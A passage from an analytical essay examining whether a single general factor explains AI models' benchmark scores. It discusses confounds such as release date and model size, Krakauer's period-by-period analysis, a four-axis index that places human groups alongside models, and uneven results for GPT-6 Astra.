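The method assumes that one number describes a model. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It works well for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where its predictions accounted for 81 per cent of the variance on average. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

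The index also depends on weights that nobody chose deliberately. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. Legg and Hutter faced the same problem with their reference machine. Counting one benchmark twice probably doesn't change the fitted capabilities of most ordinary models much, because scores on different benchmarks are so strongly correlated. But Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

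### Why one factor appears

Scores on unrelated tests can correlate just because later models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). If the two tests had nothing in common except this improvement over time, their scores would still correlate at √0.47 × √0.72, or about 0.58.

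Krakauer then removed a straight-line time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations remained positive. A straight line may not remove the whole trend, because progress was not perfectly steady, but time seems to explain only part of the factor.

Model size may also explain the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. He supports this with a statistical model that includes size and has two large factors instead of one dominant factor. But the same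 split appeared when he left size out and only converted the scores to a different scale, so the conversion probably caused it.

Size could also be a cause of general ability, rather than a competing explanation, if adding parameters makes a model better at most tasks. A larger brain might play the same role in primates. The factor would be misleading only if it measured size and gave no further information about performance, and the remaining correlation of 0.48 suggests that it does give more.

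Language models also learn from much of the same internet text, and their developers work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI describes two explanations for the common factor in the models' scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and do so because customers want all of them. A company with more money and computing power would then improve many abilities at once.

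Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be whether the general factor predicts scores on a very unusual task, but outsiders don't know which tasks a model was trained on. Developers could test the explanation more directly by training copies of one model on different skills and measuring which other skills improve. This would be like the experiments on far transfer in people, except that the learners would start out identical.

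The results also depend on which tests are chosen. Federiakin (2025) argues in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that no set of questions, however large, can be proven to represent all of a trait like intelligence, since there are infinitely many situations in which someone could show it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, a set of picture puzzles in which the model completes a pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but a collection with more tests like the picture puzzles might have a much weaker general factor.

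### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as companies began to build different kinds of models. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
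| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were especially good at difficult mathematics and science, so they plausibly made the scores less one-dimensional.

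But the fall to 64 per cent is only suggestive, because the last period has just four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the tests were unrelated. One unusual model could also change the result a lot. By then the best models were also getting nearly everything right on the easier tests, and correlations shrink when scores hardly differ, as they did among Columbia's students.

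Krakauer has slightly better evidence for the earlier part of the fall. On five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third, with seven models in each. He says general progress cannot explain this, because the models in each period came out within a few months of one another. But the second period lasted 13 months and the third only about six, so progress had more time to raise the correlations in the second.

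He also reports that when he subtracts the general factor from all the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But an average close to this is almost guaranteed. The five tests count about equally towards the factor, so subtracting it leaves the differences between each model's scores and its own average, which must add up to roughly zero. If these differences vary equally across the five tests, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off.

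When Krakauer pools the models from all periods, the first component still explains more than 90 per cent of the variance on the four tests. Both results can be right, because the pooled models span a much wider range of ability, and a wider range enlarges a general factor in models as it does in primates.

### Adding people to the index

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added nine groups of people to an index like Epoch AI's. The groups ranged from average adults to committees of experts. People were far ahead of the models on some tests, including a visual test about simple physics on which many models did poorly and three volunteers made essentially no mistakes. On GPQA Diamond, however, the best model scored 95 per cent and specialists in the field scored 81 per cent. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing among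 the four answers.

A single index cannot reproduce both results. In Epoch AI's formula, a higher capability means a higher predicted score on every benchmark. If the outsiders rank above a model because of the physics test, the formula also predicts that they will beat it on the science questions. The Lab's one-dimensional version therefore left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removed much of the evidence against a single scale.

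The Lab then described each model and each group of people by four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a positive weight for each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Afterwards, the Lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended most on them.

| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and mathematics questions | Above all nine groups |
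| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below most other groups |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly easy question sets | Unclear, since no leading model took these tests |

The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-dimensional version did, by about 1,000 on a logarithmic measure of accuracy, with a standard error of 33. But the data include only about 50 human scores, so most of this improvement probably comes from differences among AI models. People beat the models on some tests and lose to them on others, which is stronger evidence that people don't fit on the same line as the models.

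The Lab itself doubts that the first axis measures the ability to do science. Every model since 2023 scores above all the human groups on it, although those models were hardly better scientists than the experts. On one chemistry benchmark, people with doctorates in the subject scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent. Knowing a little about every part of a field helps on questions like these, which gives an advantage to a system that has read far more than any person could.

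### How much the four-axis model can establish

Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of axes. To get a consistent set, the Lab had to add two assumptions. It required some groups of people, such as experts, to be at least as good on every axis as others, such as skilled generalists. It also made the fit favour solutions in which each version of a model improves on the last.

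The model can't be used as evidence that people form an order, because the Lab's first assumption builds in much of that order. The assumption also isn't obviously true. An expert in chemistry may well be worse at visual puzzles than a clever person with no scientific training.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, although all ten fit the scores equally well. The placements were nearly the same on the science axis. On the puzzle axis, the best models ranked higher than average adults in six runs and lower in four. Human positions varied even more on the agentic axis, so the claim that models have matched skilled generalists there is quite uncertain.

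Some of the human scores are also based on very little data. The score for skilled generalists on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark comes from one computer science student who did not especially like mathematics, and the score for experts on the same test comes from one student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. More data from ordinary people would improve the comparison, probably more than a better statistical model would.

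In a smaller comparison, Haznitrama and colleagues gave people and models versions of the same tests. In one test, they had to search boxes for hidden tokens without opening any box unnecessarily. The 11 people mostly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and they came close to a perfect score when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored almost zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description, although the description contained no new information about the boxes.

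Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect this of a strange intelligence, but some models were stranger than others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest, did worse on much the same versions of the tests as people did. Their scores correlated with the human pattern at 0.72 and 0.79, about as closely as one person's scores correlate with another's. The other eight models showed no such resemblance, or tended to do relatively well where people did badly. Models may therefore become less strange in some respects as they become more capable, though two models are not enough to establish a trend.

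### The uneven profile of a current model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, shows how much a profile can depend on how someone runs the test. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the model scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Teams of outstanding students and experts had collectively solved 35 per cent of a different set of FrontierMath problems in four and a half hours with internet access.

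The same model scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). This benchmark consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. These two results suggest that GPT-6 Astra is better than most mathematicians at very hard problems but worse than people at puzzles that need no special knowledge.

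But the Foundation reported a second ARC-AGI-3 score on the same day, 99.9 per cent. For this score, the test software used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The Foundation considers the lower score the fair comparison between models, because it comes from software that treats all companies' models alike. It is less clear which score to compare with people's. Krakauer likens testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write. On that view, the second score is at least as relevant, and the model's apparent weakness at these puzzles almost disappears.

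The weakness was also shrinking quickly. When the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. Uneven scores at one moment are therefore poor evidence of a lasting limit on what machines can do.

### Ranking across kinds of mind

People and AI models can each have a general factor without both being on one scale, as can people and mice. Suppose three people and three models take a puzzle test and a science test.

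| Test-taker | Puzzles | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 70 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 80 | 40 |
| Person 3 | 90 | 60 |
| Model 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 75 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 90 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the people and among the models, so the order within each group stays the same whatever positive weights the tests are given. Across all six people and models, the correlation is −0.34. Person 3 scores higher than Model 3 on puzzles and lower on science by the same margin, so which of them ranks higher depends on which test has more weight.

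The factor within each group leaves out the strengths that its members share. People share good eyesight and years of handling objects, and language models share training on an enormous amount of text.

A fourth model that scored 95 on both tests would rank above everyone in the table, so the two groups need not remain unranked. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that, if recent progress continues, models will match experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. Those dates could easily be wrong by years, but the scores give no reason to think that people will keep an advantage on these puzzles forever.

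The scores contradict the idea, behind Bostrom's image of the train, that machines pass the human level at a single moment. By the Lab's estimates, models were already ahead of experts on the science tests in 2023, but in summer 2026 it was still uncertain whether they had passed average adults on the puzzles.
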